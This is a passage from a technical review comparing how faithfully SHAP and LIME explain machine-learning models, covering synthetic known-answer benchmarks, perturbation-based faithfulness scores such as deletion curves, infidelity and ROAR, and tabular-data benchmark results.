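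LIME was far ahead on all seven real datasets, and on three of them SHAP did no better than random numbers. SHAP probably scored low because the software filled in absent features with zeros, in which case KernelSHAP returns roughly the weight times the input. The last column supports this explanation, since the plain gradient scored 1.000 on every dataset but fell to roughly SHAP's level when multiplied by the input.

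Integrated gradients normally ends with the same multiplication. When Agarwal and colleagues switched that step off, the method scored 1.000. SHAP's low scores therefore come mostly from the choice of target and don't show that it calculated its own quantity badly. SHAP probably scored much better on the synthetic data because most of those features have similar values after scaling, so multiplying by them barely changes the order.

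The settings also suited LIME. Agarwal and colleagues turned off binning and drew LIME's samples close to the input, so it estimated the model's slopes, which are proportional to the weights in a logistic regression. The results are strong evidence that this version of LIME can find a linear model's weights, but weak evidence about LIME's default version for tabular data.

### XAI-Bench: Shapley values as the target

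*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a benchmark whose target, a model's true Shapley values, suits SHAP. In its basic setup, the features are normally distributed, and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, which the researcher sets. Because the distribution is known, XAI-Bench can calculate a trained model's expected output for any set of known features and derive the Shapley values from these outputs. By default, it uses the conditional value function, which fills in unknown features according to their distribution given the known ones.

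The table shows the correlation between three methods' attributions and the true Shapley values, where 1 is perfect. SHAPR is a version of KernelSHAP that allows for correlated features.

| Model and data | SHAPR | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, nonlinear formula, ρ = 0.5 | 0.930 | 0.810 | 0.711 |
| Decision tree, simulated wine data | 0.945 | 0.825 | 0.745 |
| Decision tree, simulated forest-fire data | – | 0.870 | 0.779 |

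SHAP beat LIME each time, as one would expect when the target is Shapley values. But in the experiments that included all three methods, SHAPR beat SHAP by more than SHAP beat LIME. Even when the target was Shapley values, the handling of correlated features mattered at least as much as the choice between SHAP and LIME. SHAP also beat LIME in a test that removes one feature at a time, by 0.651 to 0.524 for the neural network.

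Liu and colleagues then repeated this removal test with different levels of correlation between the features. With a linear formula and independent features, most methods scored above 0.9. At a correlation of 0.99, LIME's score fell by up to about 90%.

This fall is hard to interpret because the target changes along with the data. Suppose a model outputs x₂ and ignores x₁. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both equal 1 for the input being explained. Learning x₁ alone raises the expected output from 0 to ρ, because x₁ gives information about x₂. The conditional Shapley values are therefore

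$$\phi_1=\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_2=1-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With independent features, the target values are 0 and 1. At a correlation of 0.99, they are 0.495 and 0.505, although the model still does not use x₁. LIME's coefficients of 0 and 1 describe the model's calculation correctly in both cases, but at the higher correlation they are far from the target. With the interventional value function, which XAI-Bench also offers, the target would stay at 0 and 1.

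The removal test has a related problem. If a feature can be predicted almost exactly from the remaining ones, removing it hardly changes the model's expected output, however large its weight.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) compared five methods on XAI-Bench and found that correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. At high correlation, the methods based on Shapley values did worse than MAPLE, which fits a linear model to training examples similar to the input. This fits the pattern in Liu and colleagues' results, but part of the effect may again arise because the correct attributions themselves change with correlation.

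They also found that explanations got worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME's. LIME's probably got worse because it has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples. Their abstract gives no scores, so it's unclear how large LIME's disadvantage was or which settings produced it. Alkhonini and Fkih add that exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features, and that a reliable comparison needs several random seeds. The ten-feature limit is serious because the HELOC credit data has more than 20.

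### Truth about the model and truth about the data

An explanation can be right about a model but wrong about the data the model learned from. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, only features A and B determine the outcome, but C and D are correlated with them, so a model could rely on C and D and still be very accurate. An explanation that names C and D would describe that model correctly, but it would count as wrong in a test based on the formula that generated the data.

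Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection to XAI-Bench. It doesn't apply to the Shapley scores above, because Liu and colleagues calculate that target from the trained model's outputs.

Many researchers use SHAP and LIME to learn about the data. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used one or both methods and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data, such as which product features customers prefer.

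To test whether such conclusions are safe, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with a linear formula and trained a neural network that classified 86% of the test cases correctly. They then checked whether each method recovered the features' true effects on the outcome. SHAP was no better than random numbers at finding the effects' signs or their order. LIME, again without binning, did better on both, but the researchers found neither method satisfactory.

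Much of SHAP's failure again comes from how the test defines the correct answer. One simulated applicant, John, had no late payments in the past two years, and SHAP gave this feature its largest positive value. The test counts the sign as wrong because the true effect of late payments is negative. But the average applicant had about 12 late payments, so John was about 1.7 standard deviations below average. Multiplying −1.7 by the feature's weight of −0.75 gives a direct contribution of about +1.3, so his clean record is a good reason for his score to be above average.

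SHAP also gave its largest negative value to John's marital status, although being married slightly raises the true score. The choice of target doesn't explain this error, because John is married and the correct value is positive under either target. Either the network learned the wrong effect or SHAP described the network badly, and the test can't show which.

Ragodos and colleagues showed that SHAP did much better when they divided each value by the feature's distance from its average, which recovers the feature's weight if the model is linear. In the loan data, SHAP's average rank correlation with the true effects rose from near 0 to about 0.6. Both methods also did better when the researchers made the features independent, and LIME's average rank correlation rose by about 0.2.

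They then generated 100 datasets with up to 100 independent features and a linear boundary between two classes. The models' accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. With more than 20 features, LIME generally found only about half the signs, and SHAP found fewer than half.

LIME's result is surprisingly poor. If a linear classifier gets 82% of such cases right and the errors in its weights are spread evenly, about 87% of its weights should have the right sign. LIME's score may be low because both methods' software can drop a feature by giving it zero, which the measure appears to count as a wrong sign. This would also explain why SHAP fell below the one-half that its formula predicts. The experiment is a good reason not to treat either method's output as true effects, but it doesn't show that the methods got half the signs wrong for the models they explained.

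*VARSHAP* (2025) applies the explanation methods to the known formula itself as well as to a neural network, which can separate the explanation method's errors from the network's. The formula involves no training, so any error in explaining it must come from the explanation method.

*EXACT* (2024), which describes another benchmark platform, argues that methods should first correctly identify which features are important in the data, because nobody can understand a model with many features without knowing the distribution behind it. This is a reasonable standard for a scientist studying a disease. But the claim that SHAP is more faithful than LIME is about the model, so a test of it has to use the model's behaviour as its target.

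### Recent tests with nonlinear formulas

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested LIME and Deep SHAP on three kinds of synthetic data with 20 features, most of them pure noise. The table gives the average rank correlation with the target and the share of each attribution that went to noise features.

| Formula behind the data | LIME: rank correlation | SHAP: rank correlation | LIME: share on noise | SHAP: share on noise |
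|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.696 | 0.642 | 17% | 16% |
| Nonlinear, five relevant features | 0.358 | 0.511 | 62% | 41% |
| Products of features | 0.230 | 0.466 | 63% | 50% |

On the linear data, LIME did slightly better than SHAP, even though the target was the size of w × (x − average), which is SHAP's own formula. The gap is about as large as the variation between the four runs, so the result is best treated as a tie. On the nonlinear data, SHAP did clearly better.

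For the nonlinear target, however, Katakam multiplied the true formula's slope for each feature by that feature's distance from its average, and neither SHAP nor LIME estimates this product. Suppose the formula is x₀x₁ + x₂, the features are independent with averages of 0, and their values are 1, 1.5 and 1. The target is then 1.5 for x₀, 1.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Exact SHAP values split the product x₀x₁ equally, so they are 0.75 for x₀, 0.75 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. SHAP would be penalized for ranking x₂ first, although its values are correct by its own definition. A LIME coefficient that estimates the slope would also be penalized, because the target multiplies the slope by a distance.

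Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, also multiplies a slope by the distance from the average, after filtering out directions in which the model's output varies little. It had the highest rank correlation on all three kinds of data. The share of attribution given to noise features is more informative about LIME and SHAP than rank correlation is, because the slope and the Shapley value of an irrelevant, independent feature are both zero. On this measure SHAP has a real advantage on the nonlinear data. Some of the attribution to noise features may still come from the network, which can learn to use irrelevant features.

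*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tested both methods on three synthetic datasets with four features each and found a less stable ranking. On one dataset, LIME scored 0.993 for correctness and SHAP scored between 0.22 and 0.24. On another, LIME scored 0.000 and SHAP just over 0.3. On the third, LIME led again, with 0.259 to SHAP's 0.14 or less. Small differences in these scores mean little, because the paper chose its target numbers only to match known rankings. For four features in descending order, for example, it used 4, 2, 1 and 0, but 10, 2, 1 and 0 would have been equally justified.

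### Models that nobody built for a test

Known-answer experiments are good for finding the cause of a failure because a researcher can change the correlation between features, or the number of features, while holding the rest of the formula fixed. A single clear case is also enough to show that a method fails at a particular task. But these experiments can't by themselves establish how often the failure occurs in practice, which depends on how closely real data and models resemble those in the experiment.

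Sithakoul (2024), in *BEExAI*, notes that XAI-Bench's synthetic data may not represent real-world cases accurately. Liu and colleagues concede there is "almost certainly a gap" and tried to narrow it by imitating real datasets. For their wine data, they drew 11 features from bell curves with the same correlations as the real measurements and took the quality scores from similar real wines. Models trained on the real and simulated data then had similar explanations on real test cases. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the explanations agreed, because the correct attributions for the real wines remained unknown.

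For most trained models, researchers can't fill that gap by asking which features ought to matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears in photographs only against trees. The model may be recognising the trees rather than the bird. An explanation that highlights the trees would then be faithful to the model, and it would be a mistake to judge it against an outline of the bird.

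Ragodos and colleagues tested their approach on real home-loan applications, using coefficients from a published econometric study as the ground truth. Their adjustments improved the results of both methods on at least one measure. But those coefficients are themselves estimates from another model, so the experiment tests agreement with the econometric study more than with the neural networks being explained.

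The results that follow from algebra are the most likely to hold for other models. For example, SHAP values will differ from slopes in any linear model. The size of LIME's disadvantage on products of features is much less certain, because it depends on the formula, the settings and the target. Katakam also compared the methods on two real datasets, using a removal test because the correct attributions were unknown. LIME and SHAP scored almost the same, with 0.395 and 0.397 respectively on income data and 0.374 and 0.376 on credit data (lower is better). The test measures overall feature rankings, so these scores don't contradict SHAP's lead on individual nonlinear predictions, but they provide no evidence that the lead extends to real data.

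Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers with a particular application convert their own dataset into a synthetic one. A bank, for example, would have to choose a target, but could then convert its loan data and test how well LIME and SHAP perform with correlations like those among its applicants.

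## How faithfulness is scored when the right answer is unknown

When the correct attributions are unknown, as they are for a credit model in actual use, researchers alter the input, run the model again and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. These scores can't settle whether SHAP or LIME is more faithful, because each score depends on an assumption about what an attribution should predict, and that assumption often favours one of the methods.

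Faithfulness can be scored in many ways. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations. They sorted the measures into 41 groups, covering faithfulness and other qualities such as stability, and found no agreed standard. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, count nine scores for faithfulness alone in Quantus, an evaluation toolkit. One of the nine requires images as input, so they had to reshape each table row into an image-like format to use it.

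### Removing features in order of importance

A deletion curve tests the order in which an explanation ranks the features. The researcher removes the top-ranked feature, records the output, removes the next one as well, and carries on until nothing is left. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve counts as faithful. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, paired this with an insertion curve, which starts from a blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. There the output should rise quickly, and a large area is better. A close relative, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops over the first L removals:

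$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[f(x)-f(x^{(k)})\bigr]$$

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k removals. All three scores depend only on the ranking. An explanation that gives income 5 and savings 4 scores the same as one that gives income 500 and savings 4.

Deletion and insertion can favour different maps of the same image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion mostly tests the model near the original image, while insertion starts far from it. A map that spreads importance widely does well on insertion because useful secondary detail returns early, and a sharply focused map does well on deletion.

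For text, researchers often score a set R of selected words instead of a full ranking:

$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})$$

Sufficiency is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the input contains only the words in R, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are removed, so higher is better.

Suppose a film review contains "superb", "brilliant" and "funny". The model's probability that the review is positive is 0.8 if "superb" or "brilliant" or both are present, plus 0.2 if "funny" is present, so it is 1 for the full review. If the explanation may name only one word, "superb" is better on sufficiency, because the probability is 0.8 when only "superb" is kept and 0.2 when only "funny" is kept. "Funny" is better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.2, while removing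 "superb" changes nothing since "brilliant" is still there.

SHAP, with a blank text as background, gives 0.4 to each of the two strong words and 0.2 to "funny", so it would name a strong word and win on sufficiency. LIME with a very narrow kernel gives the strong words 0 and "funny" 0.2, so it would win on comprehensiveness. (At ordinary widths, LIME would choose a strong word too.)

### Matching the size of the change

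Faithfulness correlation uses the attributions themselves. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

$$\operatorname{corr}_{S:\,|S|=k}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Bigr)$$

The researcher picks random groups of k features, sets the features in each group to a baseline value, and correlates the groups' total attributions with the resulting drops in the model's output. This assumes that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects.

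Because every group has the same size, adding a constant to all the attributions doesn't change the score. Suppose three features have attributions of 1, 2 and 3, and we subtract 4 from each. The new values are −3, −2 and −1, so all three features now count against the prediction instead of for it. But the total for any two features falls by 8, so the correlation stays the same. SHAP therefore doesn't score higher here for having attributions that add up to the right total.

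Infidelity does penalise errors of size and sign. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the average squared difference between the change that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD}=E_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, and a lower score is better. The researcher chooses which changes to draw and how often, and this choice can determine the result.

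In the earlier example of the patient with fever and cough, SHAP gave each symptom +1 for its effect on the sickness score, and the LIME-style surrogate gave each −1/3. Removing one symptom raises the score from 2 to 5, whereas SHAP's values imply a fall and LIME's coefficients imply a rise. Removing both lowers the score from 2 to 0, exactly the drop implied by SHAP's total, while LIME's coefficients imply a small rise.

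| Removals in the test | Infidelity of SHAP | Infidelity of LIME-style coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| One symptom at a time | 16 | 7.1 |
| Both symptoms together | 0 | 7.1 |
| Fever, cough or both, equally often | 10.7 | 7.1 |

LIME scores better than SHAP if more than four-ninths of the removals take away a single symptom, and SHAP scores better if fewer do. When the three removals are equally common, attributing −1/3 to each symptom scores at least as well as any other pair of attributions.

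### A score that copies the explainer

Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds well beyond one example. If the test changes one feature at a time very slightly, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If it switches features off with the frequencies of the Shapley kernel, the best attribution (multiplied by the input when features aren't simply on or off) is the Shapley value. A low infidelity for SHAP may therefore mean only that the test removed features much as SHAP does. Han and colleagues' experiments had the same problem, since zeros favoured one group of methods and added noise favoured another.

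An explainer can also search directly for the explanation that scores best. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME with a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best-scoring one. Both were typically limited to 1,000 passes through the model. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, keeping only LIME's words lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 20 points on average, while keeping only the random search's words raised it by 1.5 points.

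This result is fair if the user wants a few words that are enough to produce the prediction. It isn't evidence that LIME describes the model badly in general, because LIME isn't designed to find such a set. LIME scored better than random search on comprehensiveness for most of the datasets.

### LIME's R² and SHAP's exact total

LIME's software reports how well the surrogate fits, as a weighted R²:

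$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2}{\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-\bar f)^2}$$

where f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always giving the average.

LIME minimises the numerator of the fraction, so apart from the small effect of its penalty, no other linear explanation with the same features can have a higher R² on the same samples with the same weights. SHAP therefore could not have scored higher in the sickness example, where the LIME-style surrogate has an R² of about 0.015 and SHAP's attributions, scored with LIME's weights, get about −1.2.

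The R² is still useful as a warning about LIME's own explanation. At a value of 0.015, a linear rule captures almost nothing of how this score behaves, so a doctor has little reason to trust the coefficients of −1/3. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) proposes an easier measure to read, which is the proportion of altered inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same output, or outputs within a chosen tolerance. But this proportion still depends on which altered inputs are counted.

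SHAP's local accuracy has the same weakness as a test. Exact SHAP values add up to the required total by construction, so checking the sum can catch a software error or poor sampling but can't show that SHAP divided the total well. For the sickness score, attributions of +10 for fever and −8 for cough also add up to 2.

### What replaces a removed feature

A removed feature needs a replacement value, and the choice of value can change which method scores better. The bank in the earlier example scores applicants by 4 × income + 2 × savings + years in the job. For the applicant with income 5.1, savings 2 and 8 years in the job, LIME without binning ranks income first, then savings, then years. SHAP, with its values ordered from most positive to most negative, ranks years first, then income, then savings. The applicant's score starts at 32.4, and the table shows it after each removal.

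| Replacement value | Removing features in LIME's order | Removing features in SHAP's order |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12, 8, 0 | 24.4, 4, 0 |
| Column average | 32, 34, 31 | 29.4, 29, 31 |

The output falls faster with LIME's order when zeros replace the features, and faster with SHAP's order when averages replace them, although the model and both explanations are the same. SHAP's advantage in the second row is expected because, for this model, each feature's SHAP value is exactly the change in output from replacing that feature with its average.

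For images, Petsiuk and colleagues replace missing pixels differently for their insertion and deletion curves. Insertion starts from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges, because restoring an oval patch on a plain grey canvas could make a classifier predict a balloon. Deletion uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often identify what a small blurred patch contained. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the two scores differ in the replacement used as well as in whether pixels are added or removed.

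### Inputs the model never saw in training

Removal tests, like the explainers themselves, run the model on off-distribution inputs, such as an applicant with no income and eight years in a job. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if the model does badly on such inputs, nobody can tell whether important information was lost or the input was just unfamiliar. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

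Hase and colleagues think this argument needs strengthening, because for any one trained model, replacing the features is clearly what caused the drop. They object instead that a model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start its training, while users expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. For example, if a model is trained on single words and then tested by replacing the word with a blank marker, every test relies on the model's output for a marker that it never saw in training and learned nothing about.

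Their remedy is to train the model on damaged inputs too, by adding a copy of each training text with the same label but most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on damaged texts. With this training, random search's comprehensiveness score fell on every dataset, by up to 24 points, so some of its earlier success had probably come from exploiting the model's odd behaviour on unfamiliar texts.

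A bank could adopt this before it puts a model into use, but an outside auditor who can only query the model can't retrain it. The auditor can still choose the replacement carefully. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from texts given to ordinary models. The models stayed most accurate when they hid the words from the attention mechanism or replaced them with a mask marker. Averaging over words that another model considered plausible, which resembles conditional SHAP, was regularly more than ten points worse than the best option, possibly because the substitutes changed what the sentences meant.

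### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The researcher uses the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top 10%, 30% or more in each with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting because training runs can produce slightly different networks.

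"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested retraining after removing features on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately used the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until the removals reached the informative features.

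Retraining makes the altered inputs familiar, but it means that ROAR tests a different model from the one the method explained. Suppose a credit model uses one of two identical columns. A correct explanation identifies that column, the researcher deletes it, and the retrained model uses the copy instead with no loss of accuracy. ROAR then gives the correct explanation no credit. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest testing several levels of removal, so that accuracy falls sharply once all the copies are gone. This helps to detect redundancy, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

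ROAR also can't score an explanation of a single prediction, and it takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets to test 18 variants of gradient-based methods. Applying ROAR to LIME would take more than a billion model runs just to explain the ImageNet training set, because LIME by default runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of each image.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR is also biased towards blurred attribution maps. Blurring a map uses no information about the network, so it can't make the map more informative about the network. Yet one kind of blur, applied before running ROAR, improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another improved it in 74. For ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce side effects of this sort, the figures were 78 and 76.

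The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. A network retrained on bird photographs was 71% accurate when half of each image had been replaced as scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate when the replaced half was one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can fill in scattered gaps far more easily than a large hole. Blurring an explanation map gathers its top-ranked pixels into blobs. LIME scores whole superpixels, so its top-ranked pixels are already grouped, and it would probably have an advantage over a SHAP map made of single pixels in any test of this kind.

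Song and colleagues also give a two-pixel example in which only the first pixel determines an image's label. A faithful map highlights whichever pixel the model relies on. A rule that always highlights the first pixel gets a better ROAR score than the faithful map, although it contains no information about the model.

### Explanations that look right

Asking people whether an explanation makes sense is a poor test of faithfulness, because a correct explanation can look wrong. If a model recognises a bird by the trees around it, for example, a correct explanation will highlight the trees. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation looks odd, people can't reliably tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault.

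The method with the most plausible explanations can also differ from the one with the most faithful explanations. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) scored eight methods on film reviews in which people had marked the phrases that justified each rating. SHAP's explanations agreed best with the marked phrases, but DeepLIFT had the best overall faithfulness scores. If a user finds SHAP's explanations more convincing than LIME's, this may show only that SHAP's look more like the reasons a person would give.

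### Tests of the scores themselves

A faithfulness score can be checked by applying it to an explanation that ignores the model. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, shifted one feature at a time and measured the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the changes in output. Random attributions scored about 0. On housing data LIME scored 0.71 and SHAP 0.63, and on wine data they scored 0.31 and 0.29, so both methods carry some information about the models. LIME's small lead is weaker evidence that it is more faithful, because shifting every feature by the same amount measures something closer to a slope than to a Shapley value.

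Some scores fail this check. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) reports that random maps outscored some real methods on certain area-under-the-curve measures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested four explanation methods, including Deep SHAP, on 10,000 small photographs, along with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network. When they removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, so that a slow fall in the network's output counted as good, the edge detector was among the best. It gives low ranks to large plain areas, and repainting those in an average colour removes little that the network uses.

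The results for SHAP show how easily a ranking can change. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, SHAP scored best if random colours replaced them, but gradient times input scored best if the average colour replaced them. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, SHAP scored worse than the edge detector. Across images, SHAP's faithfulness correlation for single pixels had no relationship with its AOPC for the highest-ranked pixels.

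Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a score ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The highest value for any version of any score was 0.48, and researchers often treat values below about 0.65 as unreliable. An average over thousands of images can therefore look precise but be a poor guide to which method explains the next image better. These figures show that the scores can fail, but they don't establish how often, because the study tested only one network on one dataset.

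Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, explain why such checks can't go further. To confirm that a score measures faithfulness, researchers would have to compare it with the correct explanations, and if they had those, they wouldn't need the score. They can still test whether the score is reliable. The paper's framework, MetaQuantus, makes changes to the input or the model that are too small to affect the prediction, and checks that the score barely changes. It then makes disruptive changes and checks that the score does change. In the paper's opening example, the plain gradient ranked first of three methods on one faithfulness score and last on another. A score could pass both of MetaQuantus's checks and still measure only slopes, or only Shapley-style shares.

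A common response is to use several scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) advises against treating any one score as authoritative and recommends reporting where they disagree. This is good practice, but taking a majority vote would be a mistake. If five scores replace features by their averages and one measures slopes, the vote in effect counts the property SHAP measures five times.

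Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of the disagreement between faithfulness scores isn't measurement error. They rewrite eight scores in a common form and prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. In their view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of attributions doesn't specify a claim, so the claim has to be determined from the explanation's intended use.

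Shanklin and colleagues take as their test case the notice that a US lender must send to a refused applicant, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile, then listing the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this method ranks possible notices in exactly the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation whose removals follow the Shapley kernel. The notice it selects would therefore get the best possible score on that measure for any model.

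The law is some help in deciding whether it is the right score. Under official guidance on the notices, lenders may compare an applicant with the average applicant or with those who only just passed, so a lender has grounds for measuring the applicant against a reference point. But the notices are also supposed to help people improve their next application. An applicant who can change only one thing before reapplying would learn more from an explanation that scores well when the test changes one factor at a time.

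## Benchmarks on tabular data

Neither SHAP nor LIME consistently wins benchmarks on real tabular data. KernelSHAP usually scores higher than LIME when a test replaces features with typical values from the data. LIME scores about the same or slightly higher when a test shifts features by a small amount. Findings conflict on which method is more stable. Many of these conflicts arise because some researchers ran one or both methods with settings far from the defaults.

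### Thirty-two datasets and three kinds of model

Pereira and colleagues ran the largest of the recent comparisons. They used 32 classification datasets from TabArena, a curated collection for testing models on tabular data. The datasets have 748 to 76,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 features (about 93 on average). They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model on each dataset, then explained predictions with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with its average and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 200 samples per explanation.

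For each dataset, they picked up to five cases per class that all three models predicted correctly and up to five that all three got wrong. They grouped the results into ten bands by the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. Each band has two groups of cases, correct and incorrect, which makes 20 comparisons between LIME and KernelSHAP.

The table shows averages for five of the 20. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between the features' attributions and the drops in output from removing those features, so higher is better. Pereira and colleagues reverse its sign in their tables so that lower is better for every score, but this table uses the normal sign. Selectivity is the area under a deletion curve, and sensitivity is the average change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Lower is better for both.

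| F1 band and cases | Faithfulness estimate: LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation | Selectivity: LIME | KernelSHAP | Sensitivity: LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–55%, all models right | 0.081 | 0.566 | 0.882 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.134 | 1.046 |
| 70–75%, all models right | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.170 | 1.110 |
| 90–95%, all models right | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.824 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.181 | 1.362 |
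| 95–100%, all models right | 0.254 | 0.276 | 0.909 | 0.299 | 0.291 | 0.374 | 1.399 |
| 95–100%, all models wrong | 0.502 | 0.209 | 0.987 | 0.296 | 0.309 | 0.438 | 1.456 |

KernelSHAP had the higher faithfulness estimate in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception, in the last row of the table, probably rests on few cases because such accurate models make few mistakes. On selectivity, LIME was ahead in 14 comparisons and KernelSHAP in five, but the gap was never more than 0.033. In all 20 comparisons, small input changes altered KernelSHAP's explanations more than LIME's, by a factor of 2.5 to 10.

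Ablation beat both methods on the faithfulness estimate, and its best results reached 0.98 or more in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Pereira and colleagues point out that this test and ablation work in much the same way. Both remove one feature at a time and record how the output changes, so ablation's attributions are nearly the same numbers that the test compares them with.

The same test favours KernelSHAP over LIME because both the test and KernelSHAP replace features with reference values, while this version of LIME adds Gaussian noise and estimates slopes. The bank in the earlier example scores applicants by 4 × income + 2 × savings + years in the job. Replacing each of the example applicant's features with its average lowers the score by 0.4, −2 and 3 points respectively. These drops are exactly the SHAP values, so SHAP's faithfulness estimate is 1. LIME's slopes of 4, 2 and 1 are also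 correct, but their correlation with the drops is −0.35. LIME's low scores in the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that it estimated the slopes badly.

Selectivity depends only on the order in which a method ranks the features, and the three methods scored almost the same on it. Either their rankings were about equally good, or selectivity doesn't separate good rankings from bad ones on these datasets. A set of random attributions would have helped to distinguish these possibilities, but the benchmark didn't include one.

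Pereira and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how well its explanations scored. Explanations scored only slightly worse on cases that every model got wrong than on cases that every model got right. Some scores were more closely related to the number of features, especially the score for how widely an explanation spread importance across features (correlation 0.71).

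### Models with nearly equal accuracy

Spieker and colleagues asked whether explanations reflect real differences between models that predict about equally well. They trained 85 models on California house prices (8 features) and 85 on red wine quality (11 features). They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine, all tree ensembles. They explained 50 test inputs with SHAP and LIME, then checked the attributions by shifting features and rerunning the models.

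| Check | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attributions and changes in output (higher is better) | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Cases where shifting the top feature failed to change the output more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-ranked features that still affected the prediction or explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
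| Cases where the ratio of the top two attributions was wrong | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |

LIME did at least as well as SHAP on each of the first four checks, though most of the gaps were small. The largest gap was on the ratio of the top two attributions for housing. This is to be expected, because the test shifts every feature by the same amount, and such tests favour attributions that measure slopes.

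The last row shows a possible advantage for SHAP. The 16 housing models form 120 pairs, and for a typical house, the two models' top features differed in about 12 of those pairs under SHAP and about four under LIME. For wine, LIME gave the same top feature for almost every model and input. Either that feature dominates in all the wine models, or LIME fails to show differences between them. Spieker and colleagues do not resolve this.

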